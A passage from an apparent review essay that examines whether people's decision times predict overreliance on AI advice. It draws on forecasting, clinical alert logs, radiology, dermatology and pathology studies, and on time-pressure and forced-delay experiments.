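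### Forecasters who are too fast or too slow

Most experiments on advice score answers as right or wrong, but forecasts can be scored by how far they miss. Moritz, Siemsen and Kremer (2014), in *Judgmental Forecasting*, studied people who predicted the next values of a series, such as demand for a product, from its past values. Their forecast errors were larger when they decided very quickly or very slowly. These forecasters had no algorithm's recommendation to accept or reject, so the result concerns thinking time in general and doesn't show how well people check advice.

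The forecasters also took the cognitive reflection test, three questions that tend to prompt quick, wrong answers. Those who scored well tended to make smaller forecasting errors, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence. According to the Carlson School of Management's *Cognitive Reflection and Forecasting* (2014), an article from Siemsen's university, high scorers also avoided very fast and very slow answers. The article treats slowness as a sign of overthinking, but an erratic series could make forecasters both slower and less accurate.

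Moritz and colleagues partly avoided that difficulty by manipulating decision speed, and found that this could improve forecasts. So decision time can affect accuracy as well as reflect how hard the problem is. But if very fast and very slow decisions are both bad, a person who already decides slowly might gain more from speeding up than from slowing down.

A correlation test can also miss a pattern like this. Suppose forecasters who take 5, 20 and 35 seconds miss by 12, 8 and 12 units on average. The correlation between time and error is exactly zero, even though those who take 20 seconds are more accurate. A near-zero correlation between speed and overreliance, like the one in the 2024 alien experiments, therefore rules out only a steady trend. Researchers who suspect that medium-speed decisions are best need to compare fast, medium and slow decisions separately.

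At many companies, software produces a recommended forecast that staff can accept or change. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, describes a study of over 60,000 forecasts at four companies. On average, the changes staff made improved accuracy. Large changes tended to improve it and small ones to reduce it, probably because people made large changes when they had information the software lacked, such as plans for a promotion. The study sorted the changes by size, not by how long people took to make them.

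Few researchers have timed people as they accept or adjust a forecast from software or an AI. The drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues comes close, but its participants gave a yes-or-no prediction, not a number. A study that timed adjustments to sales forecasts would need to account for their size. If larger adjustments take longer, as they did in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, slow adjustments would look better than fast ones simply because people were using the larger ones to add information about promotions.

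### Cutting the time available

Comparing people who naturally decide quickly or slowly doesn't show whether time itself makes a difference, so some experimenters have put people under time pressure. In their second 2024 experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people spend 20 minutes on puzzles that involved prescribing medicines to aliens. Some saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed without penalty. The rest saw no timer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best medicine that earned half marks 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance.

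| When the advice appeared | Timer | Average time per puzzle | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| After an initial answer | No | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| After an initial answer | Yes | 55 s | 76% | 44% |
| Never | No | 86 s | 66% | – |
| Never | Yes | 44 s | 51% | – |

The timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice appeared with the puzzle. Because the researchers decided who saw a timer, this is much better evidence that hurrying causes overreliance than any comparison of fast and slow people. Among people who had to give an answer before seeing the advice, the rise was 8 points, which the researchers describe as marginal.

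Scores fell by only 3 points in both groups. The AI gave wrong or second-best advice on 40% of puzzles, so an 18-percentage-point rise in overreliance affected about 7% of all puzzles, and some of those answers still earned half marks. At these average speeds, a person who saw the advice with the puzzle would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the timer and 16 without it. Whether the extra speed is worth the lower scores depends on how much harm wrong prescriptions and longer waits do to patients.

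When participants had no advice, the timer cut their scores from 66% to 51%. The AI alone would have scored about 70%, so participants without a timer were nearly as good as the AI. Hurried participants relied on the AI more, but they also had more reason to, because they were much worse than the AI on their own.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, studied a task where relying on the machine made even more sense. Participants steered a ship on a screen and tried to tell from the movements of six other ships which one was stalking or hunting them. In the team's earlier experiments, people without an aid were right about half the time. When an automated aid highlighted the most likely ship, participants often followed it and became faster and more accurate, though they would have done better if they had followed it more often. A slow decision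 in such a task may mean that someone is working through evidence that the aid has already combined more reliably.

The first alien experiment, with 159 people, had less clear results. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against a timer kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. Practice could explain some of this, but if the habit is real, reviewers who learn to hurry during a busy week may not slow down when the queue shrinks.

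### What people fall back on when they hurry

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an initial answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. On eight of the 24 reviews, people earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. On another eight, they could earn the same bonus but were fined 80 cents for a wrong answer. On the remaining eight, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

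With the time limit, people took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, and accuracy fell slightly. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Haduong and Smith attribute the lower accuracy to heavier reliance on the AI, but their figures don't fit that explanation well. In the two groups that saw explanations with the advice, people under the time limit were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, which is consistent with heavier reliance. But they were also less likely to switch to a right answer when the AI was right, which heavier reliance should have made more common. Together, the two declines suggest that hurrying made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

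Those rates are noisy because each person saw wrong advice on only four timed reviews. Half the advice was wrong by design, so the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, and people had much less to gain from following it than in the alien experiments.

Other experiments with an initial answer have found opposite effects of time pressure. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and others found that giving people less time to reconsider after seeing advice usually made them rely on it less, while cutting the time before the initial answer had no consistent effect. The pathologists in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* relied on advice more under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These averages combine right and wrong advice, so the increase could have made their estimates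 better or worse.

Perhaps people in a hurry settle for whichever answer they already have. When the advice appears with the case, the AI's answer is the first one available, and hurrying increases overreliance. When people have to answer first, the first answer available is their own, which would explain the findings of Cao and others and the smaller rise in overreliance among aliens' doctors who had committed to an answer. An evidence-accumulation model would predict much the same if hurrying lowers the threshold for deciding, because a head start for either answer then has more effect. The pathologists are an exception, so this explanation is tentative.

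### Extra time that does not help

More time may not improve people's decisions, even though hurrying them can make their decisions worse. When Haduong and Smith added the fine for wrong answers, people spent 40% longer on their initial answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. In two of the three groups, people also became slightly less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, by 6% among those who saw no explanation and 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. Johnson's participants also took longer when more was at stake and were no better at resisting wrong advice.

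The task may explain this. People can spot fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time, so rereading one is unlikely to reveal whether the AI is wrong. Johnson similarly suggests that the complexity of the Blockies may have left participants unsure of their own diagnoses and more willing to defer under pressure. In the alien puzzles, by contrast, all the rules and symptoms are on the screen, so a patient reader can prove that a recommendation is wrong.

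In the second alien experiment, some participants received a random mixture of puzzles with advice at the start, advice after an initial answer, and no advice. An exploratory analysis found that, under time pressure, those who overrelied most scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who overrelied less scored about the same either way. Answering first took longer for both groups, but it also made people work out an answer of their own, so the extra time itself may not have caused the improvement. Experiments that add only a wait are a better test of the effect of time.

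The advice itself can also slow decisions. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked a language model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down considerably, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any conditions.

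People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so the explanations made people worse at telling its good predictions from its bad ones. The group that saw extremely persuasive explanations was the slowest but not the most compliant. Reliance levelled off, perhaps because people did not find the exaggerated language convincing. They may have spent some of their extra time arguing with the text, which would count as deliberation but evidently didn't help them find the right answer.

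Participants may also have spent some of the extra time reading, even though timing began only after the text had appeared. The words appeared at an average of about 16 per second, roughly four times as fast as most adults read, so many participants would still have been reading when timing began. The explanations were of similar length in all three styles, so reading time shouldn't have made decisions slower with the extremely persuasive ones unless people read those more carefully or reread them. If they did, it had no visible benefit. About 23% of the people who saw either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

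## Times recorded in clinical work

A hospital system can log more decisions in a month than most laboratory experiments collect. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, counted about 72,000 pop-up alerts a month at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. A clinician has to respond to such an alert before going back to work, so the software can record alert dwell time, the time from the alert's appearance to its dismissal. Researchers have also timed radiologists, dermatologists and pathologists as they read images with and without AI. Most of these studies involve working clinicians, but few compare decision times when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

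### How long clinicians spend on an alert

In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) showed that hospitals could calculate dwell time from existing log files. They used 25,965 drug-interaction warnings from a three-year period. The median dwell time was 8 seconds. The longest was about 82 minutes (4,913 seconds), which must have included something other than reading a warning. Residents took longer than other prescribers. The ten most frequent warnings made up a third of the total, and prescribers dismissed them faster than warnings that appeared only once.

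Elias and colleagues analysed 1.2 million alerts from Duke's system about missing data, billing requirements, forgotten tasks and risks to patients. They left out drug-interaction warnings because the system could not time them accurately. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. The researchers think many responses in under 2 seconds were habitual, but they couldn't rule out that clinicians had understood the alerts.

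The minimum-time argument from the Cigna case seems to apply here. One of Duke's most common alerts is a 36-word notice that nobody has entered the patient's weight for calculating doses. At about four words a second, reading it takes 9 seconds, yet inpatient alerts in that category had a median dwell time of 2.1 seconds. If this alert was typical of its category, few clinicians can have read it through. But a clinician who has seen the alert before can understand it from the first few words, so a better test than dwell time is whether they then enter the weight.

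The 67% is also a share of alerts, not of clinicians. The busiest 5% of clinicians saw 41% of all the alerts, averaging 169 a month each, while the median clinician saw 12. A small group of clinicians could therefore account for many of the fast responses.

### When the quick answer is a rejection

A clinician who wants to move on accepts the fracture software's label, but the easiest way past a prescribing alert is usually to override it and keep the order. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which prescribers overrode up to 95% of alerts. A two-second override is hard to interpret as trust in the software, although the measure Kohn and colleagues describe would count it as trust.

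Suppose a doctor overrides 100 drug warnings in two seconds each, and 10 of them concern a real danger. The doctor has made 90 appropriate rejections and 10 errors of underreliance. A colleague just as quickly accepts 100 fracture labels, 6 of them wrong, making 94 appropriate acceptances and 6 errors of overreliance. The two logs could contain identical times, which might show that neither doctor checked anything, but not whether each tended to accept or reject the advice.

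At Duke, dwell time differed little between accepting and canceling an alert. Clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an inpatient alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel one. For outpatient alerts, they took 3.5 seconds to accept and 3.1 seconds to cancel. Accepting could also mean just acknowledging an alert, so the recorded answer doesn't always show whether the clinician followed the advice. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* likewise found that clinicians saved no time by postponing an alert about smoking instead of completing it, partly because postponed alerts came back.

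In an evidence-accumulation model, a habit of overriding would be a starting-point bias towards rejection, and the resulting errors would be ignored warnings.

### Repetition and seniority

The most frequent drug warnings may be the best known or the least serious, so the logs cannot show whether repetition itself made prescribers faster. Baysari and colleagues tested this with 127 university students, who ordered 60 drugs on a training version of a hospital prescribing system. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the student's group. Everyone then placed the same 20 additional orders and saw the same 10 alerts. Students were supposed to cancel the order when an alert identified a real error, as five did, and override the other five, which were irrelevant.

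| Share of earlier orders with an alert | Median dwell time on the final 10 alerts | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen many alerts were about a third faster than those who had seen few. Baysari and colleagues suggest they had learned that reading alerts was unnecessary, since nobody told them when an override was wrong. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and dwell time did not predict whether a student responded correctly, so the faster students may instead have learned where to look.

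Overriding was correct for half the alerts, so the overall accuracy could hide a growing habit of overriding. Students did make most of their mistakes by overriding alerts that pointed to a real error, which is underreliance. They had little clinical knowledge and were told to work as quickly as possible, so practising doctors might respond differently.

Professionals also sped up when responding to a new alert at Duke. It told outpatient clinicians that a patient's blood pressure was uncontrolled and asked them to choose or write an explanation. The median time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. A clinician who knows the menu could well look at the blood pressure and choose an option in 6 seconds, but could also spend that time choosing the same option as always without thinking about the patient. The clinicians' explanations would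 help distinguish these possibilities, because a clinician who considers each patient should not always give the same one.

Residents spent longer on drug warnings than other prescribers did, and all three views can account for this. Those who take speed as a sign of poor scrutiny would say the other prescribers had stopped reading the warnings, while those who take it as a sign of skill would say they already knew the interactions and needed only the names of the two drugs. Those who think times mean little without choices would also need the logs to show who missed more of the warnings that mattered.

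At Duke, residents spent an average of 174.8 seconds a month on alerts and senior doctors 174.0. Elias and colleagues attribute the differences between professional groups largely to how many alerts each group saw rather than how long it spent on each one. This slightly favours the skill explanation. Knowing pharmacology speeds up a judgment about two drugs but not a response to a reminder to enter a patient's weight, whereas a habit of dismissing alerts should speed up both. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies covered different hospitals as well as different alerts.

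Researchers often describe the habit of ignoring alerts as "alert fatigue", but they rarely measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. Only three reported how often clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This requires someone to judge which alerts deserved action, which is more work than calculating a median decision time but would distinguish clinicians who are faster because of practice from those who are neglecting alerts.

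### What extra clicks add

Clinicians at Duke spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient-safety alerts, compared with 2.6 seconds on the other types. They may have given more thought to important alerts, but safety alerts were also rare. They made up 59 of the 75 types studied but only about 4% of the alerts that appeared. Based on the published totals, an average clinician would have seen any particular safety alert less than once every three years, so its text would have been new to them almost every time.

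Safety alerts were also more likely to require typing or a change to an order. Alerts that took more than one click had a median dwell time of 6.7 seconds. The medians for each kind of response show how much the required action matters:

| How the clinician closed the alert | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 2.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Cancelled or exited | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Modified an order | 3.1 s | 3.4 s |
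| Typed a reply or chose one from a menu | 7.1 s | 6.0 s |

Elias and colleagues suggest that requiring several steps for critical alerts may increase the time clinicians spend thinking about them. But opening a menu and typing take time whether or not the clinician is thinking. On the wards, modifying an order, the response that most clearly changed a patient's care, took less than half as long as giving a typed or menu reply. Some of that work may have happened after the alert closed and timing stopped. Even so, the replies that took the most work had the longest dwell times. Elias and colleagues could not determine whether time spent on an alert affected care.

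A log of what clinicians do after an alert can give more direct evidence. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 28% of alerts that only gave information and 55% of those that recommended a medication. Even when they did not open the record, they kept the alert on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, a long time by Duke's standards.

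### Reading time as a measure of efficiency

Studies of AI in medical imaging usually record time to find out whether the software saves work. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, pathologists spent 3 minutes 41 seconds on lymph-node slides with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, but 23 of the 27 measurements came from one pathologist. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found that few studies reported reading time and that those that did defined it inconsistently. In one, AI cut reading time from 170 seconds to 66, while in another it made reading slightly slower.

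Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also treat time as a resource to be saved, although their experiment provides a good deal of evidence about reliance. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely each disease was. The radiologists spent an average of 167 seconds per patient, and the AI's estimates slowed them by about 4%. Their assessments moved closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

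Agarwal and colleagues use time to work out when a hospital should pay for a radiologist's opinion, not to predict who will accept wrong advice. They also found that radiologists became faster as they got used to the software, with no sign that the quality of their diagnoses changed. This result was incidental to their study, but it is relevant to predicting who will accept wrong advice.

The researchers attribute the radiologists' errors to how they combined the AI's estimate with their own reading. Radiologists gave the estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their reading although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI also suspects disease may count the same shadow as two pieces of evidence. Radiologists can make this mistake without rushing, so a long reading time would not protect against it.

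### Experience, speed and false alarms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm. The last two columns below show how often the radiologists said there was certainly no aneurysm at a falsely marked spot.

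| Readers (three in each group) | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | "Certainly not present" without AI | "Certainly not present" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology residents | 228 s | 164 s | 63% | 23% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 157 s | 126 s | 60% | 47% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 154 s | 118 s | 63% | 63% |

The slowest readers were the most easily misled and the fastest were not misled at all, so a hospital that looked for overreliance among its fastest readers would have picked out the wrong people. The residents reduced their reading time the most, by 28%, perhaps because they let the AI do some of the searching. The neuroradiologists reduced theirs by 23%, more than the general radiologists' 19%, but did not become more suspicious of the false marks. With three people in each group, either pattern could reflect individual habits. The times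 also cover all 20 scans combined, so they don't show whether anyone read the misleading ones unusually fast.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. A doctor in that position may study the scan carefully, conclude that the AI is wrong and order another examination anyway. The record would then show a slow decision that still followed wrong advice.

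The most experienced readers were the slowest in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore. Without AI, consultants took 81 seconds per mammogram, junior residents 70 and senior residents 58. As in the aneurysm study, AI saved junior residents the most time, reducing theirs to 50 seconds. AI saved 18 seconds on non-cancerous cases and 11 on cancerous ones, but this comparison does not separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

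In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, three readers with a year's experience had median times of about 2 to 3 seconds per case without AI, while a reader with 17 years' experience had a median of 9 seconds. With AI, the experienced reader's median fell to 3 seconds. This reader's slowest quarter of cases had taken 40 seconds or more without AI, but with it three-quarters of cases took 4 seconds or less. The AI may have resolved the difficult cases, or the reader may have stopped working through them. Accuracy did not change significantly across the study, which is mildly reassuring, but only times on the cases the AI got wrong could show whether this reader still slowed down for them.

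### Times on right and wrong AI output

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) came close to providing that comparison, because the researchers planted errors in some simulated AI drafts of radiology reports. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. But only three radiologists took part, and they reacted very differently. One went from an average of 717 seconds to 398, while another slowed from 947 to 1,015. When flawed and sound drafts were analyzed separately, reporting times for neither group differed significantly from those for ordinary reporting, but there were too few readings to conclude much from this.

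Breast screening provides a larger sample, though the examinations are grouped by the software's response and not by whether the software was right. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a median reading time of 99 seconds when the software's "safety net" warned radiologists about a suspicious area, about six times as long as for examinations tagged as normal. Disagreement probably caused some of the delay, since the warning prompts radiologists to reconsider an examination they have judged normal. But the extra step also takes time, and suspicious images take longer to read even without a warning.

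In routine hospital work, it can be hard to tell when to start timing a decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 148 radiologists who used software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They responded to its alerts within a median of 4 minutes. But the typical radiologist had opened the scan before 99.7% of alerts arrived, so some may have found the clot themselves by then. Radiologists agreed with 84% of positive AI findings and 97% of negative ones. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered the alert for 32% of notifications. This is some evidence that they checked the finding, but a radiologist who had already seen the clot had less reason to look.

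### Quick first answers in dermatology

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, used answer times to predict how people responded to advice. They had 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, diagnose images of skin lesions alone and then with support. If a person answered faster than their own average, the researchers counted the answer as confident. After seeing the support, people changed 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of the others.

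A quick initial judgment therefore went with less reliance on advice. But the researchers inferred confidence from speed, which is another reverse inference. Easy lesions could produce the same pattern, since they can be judged quickly and leave less to change. When experts' first answers disagreed with the AI, they switched in 30% of cases after a quick answer and 54% after a slow one. The plausible ranges for these figures overlap (14% to 45% and 33% to 75%).

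People spent more time on a form of AI support that did not improve their accuracy than on one that did. When the AI showed similar pictures with known diagnoses, they spent an average of 16.5 seconds per image, and their accuracy did not improve. When it listed the probability of each diagnosis, they spent 4.6 seconds, and their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

In a later experiment, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of these probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis. Correct support had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, but the altered support lowered it by 6.3, and people at every level of experience were vulnerable. The comparison of quick and slow first answers comes from the earlier experiment with unaltered advice, and it measures how often people changed their minds rather than how often wrong advice misled them.

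### Hard cases and short deadlines in pathology

Wrong advice may do the most harm on cases that people already read slowly. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* tested pathologists on two types of liver cancer. On the hardest cases, they were right 76% of the time without help but only 31% of the time when the assistant was wrong. On easier cases, the figures were 92% and 65%. Part of each drop may arise because the images the assistant got wrong were also unusually hard for people. The results suggest that pathologists relied on the assistant more when a case was difficult. If so, they may have taken a long time over some of the most harmful advice they accepted, but the comparison does not include times.

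Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, controlled the available time instead. Twenty-eight pathologists and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The rise in reliance under time pressure in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* appears to come from these same sessions. The measure behind it is

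reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the initial estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. Someone who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Someone who moves away from the AI, to 10%, still scores 0.25. Any drift in a person's estimates over the two weeks also counts as reliance, so the averages probably overstate the AI's influence.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an error when an estimate began on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, and ended on the wrong side after wrong advice. They found 19 errors in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it, or about 7% each. That rate understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 280 include cases where the AI was right. But some estimates close to 25% would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt even without advice.

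In these reversals, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe but no more frequent. But there were only 19 errors in each condition, and their size varied widely, so the difference in severity could easily be due to chance. Because the experiment varied the deadline, it doesn't show whether the people who chose to answer fastest accepted more wrong advice.

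In a further analysis of the experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the person's own first estimate. Its influence grew under time pressure. People relied on it less if they were more experienced or had felt confident about their unaided estimates, but more if they felt confident while using the AI. Even if speed were a good measure of confidence, a fast decision could therefore reflect either kind of confidence, and so either more or less reliance on the AI.

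## Experiments that force people to wait

A forced delay makes people wait before they can see a recommendation or before they can accept it. If researchers assign the delay at random, the two groups will be alike on average in skill and in the cases they see, so any difference in how they use the advice comes from the delay. These experiments test whether people gain anything from taking longer than they otherwise would, unlike time-pressure experiments, which measure what people lose when they hurry.

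But making people wait doesn't guarantee that they think about the case. They may look at their phones instead, so if a delay brings no benefit, either extra thinking didn't help or people didn't do any. How they are likely to use the time depends on when in the task the delay comes.

Suppose a clinician has to look at an unlabelled X-ray for 30 seconds before the software's label appears. The clinician can use that time to form an initial judgment, but doesn't have to. If the label appears at once but the "accept" button stays locked for 30 seconds, the clinician can compare the label with the image, but may also spend the time looking for reasons to accept it. The sequential design sets no minimum time, but it shows the label only after the clinician commits to an answer, so the clinician can't simply wait, though they can guess.

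Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The term covers measures that interrupt a habitual response and push people to think while deciding, such as checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis. Late advice can have this effect without a timer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* concluded that the recommendation in its medical scenarios often worked as a forcing function because it came at the end.

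### Waiting for a slow algorithm

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, tested the first kind of delay. In several experiments, online and in person, they varied how long an algorithm took to respond while people did simple visual recognition tasks. They compared separate groups, so nobody's experience with a fast algorithm could affect their view of a slow one.

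When algorithms were slow to respond, people followed good ones more and bad ones somewhat less. This is better evidence of improved judgment than a fall in overreliance alone, which could come from general scepticism. In interviews, participants said they often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

However, the effect was weaker for bad algorithms, which are the ones that matter for overreliance. Telling a good algorithm from a bad one is also a different skill from catching a good algorithm's occasional errors. Clinicians who use fracture software every day already know that it is usually right, and their difficulty is spotting the cases where it is wrong.

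### Three interventions tested together

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. A quarter of its suggestions were wrong because it did not recognise the main source of carbohydrates, an error that people could catch by looking at the photograph.

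The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people, who each used two designs, one in each half of the experiment. In one design, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. In a second, they answered first and could then revise. In a third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers pooled these three designs and compared them with two ordinary ones that showed the suggestion immediately. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

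| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong. People still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, not a significant change.

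Accuracy over all meals rose by only 1 point, although the 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised it by nearly 5. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that in resisting bad suggestions, people also rejected some good ones.

The experiment also can't show how much the waiting contributed. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but the reported totals imply that only about 44 people used each one, with three wrong suggestions per person, so quite large differences could have gone undetected. The designs may also have worked for different reasons. For example, someone who never clicks the button can't be misled by the suggestion, regardless of how long they think.

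Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that the forcing designs helped high scorers more than low scorers. The evidence for this is weak for the choice of ingredient. When the suggestion was wrong, correct choices rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The difference appears mainly in the whole decision, where high scorers went from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to about 6%.

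Low scorers overrelied less, following 50% of the wrong suggestions shown immediately, compared with 77% among high scorers. But they were no better at spotting the AI's errors. They more often chose a different wrong ingredient, 38% of the time compared with 16%. A hospital that counted only how often people accepted wrong suggestions would have mistaken the low scorers' own errors for resistance to bad advice.

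### More time with the advice on screen

Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, kept the advice visible throughout and varied how long people spent with it. Forty-seven people predicted whether students would pass a course, after practising on 15 examples. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks, and could not move on until the time ran out. The researchers made eight of the AI's 36 predictions wrong by reversing its answer in cases of medium difficulty that it had got right.

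People rejected 48% of the seeded errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, where the AI was usually right, they disagreed with it about 10% of the time however long they had. So the extra time seems to have helped them pick out errors, not just made them disagree more often. The extra 15 seconds could plausibly have raised the rejection rate for seeded errors by as little as 2 percentage points or as much as 27.

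The result is harder to interpret because the allotted time was a maximum as well as a minimum. The researchers chose the four durations to range from the least time people needed to ample time, so the people given 10 seconds may just have been rushed. If so, the experiment shows again that hurrying does harm, and a hospital whose clinicians already take as long as they like could not expect the same gain from making them wait.

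Rastogi and colleagues then tried giving people more time where they were likeliest to need it. The argument starts from a simple account of accuracy in a yes-or-no task:

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

where a is the share of recommendations that are right, R is the share of right ones that people accept and W is the share of wrong ones they accept. Time that lowers W is valuable when a is low. When a is high, there are few errors to catch, and time that also lowers R can do more harm than good. If the total time is limited, people should therefore spend more of it on cases where the AI is unsure.

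In the second experiment, 479 people made 40 predictions each. Some had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. The researchers gave participants three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so that they would have grounds for overruling it. These are the results for the cases on which the AI was both unsure and wrong:

| Group | Time on these cases | Correct answers |
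|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | about 18 s | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 s | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, with its confidence shown | 25 s | 43.8% |

The extra time had almost no effect by itself. People working alone for 25 seconds were right 62% of the time, so 25 seconds was enough to work out many of the answers. People who had the same 25 seconds but saw a wrong prediction were right 38% of the time, so the advice led them to miss answers they could have found.

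Telling people that the AI was unsure helped, but every group that saw the AI's confidence also got the adjusted times, so showing the confidence might have worked just as well without the wait. Over all 40 cases, the four groups with AI scored between 61.0% and 61.9%, no better than people without it.

The extra time may have backfired slightly. When the AI was confident, people whose time depended on its confidence agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the other groups that were not told its confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people who got long waits only on the AI's weakest cases came to underestimate it.

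### Answering first

In *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues varied when people saw the advice but didn't make anyone wait a set time. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, as in a passport check, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Three experiments compared showing the advice with the photographs to showing it later or only on request. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any experiment.

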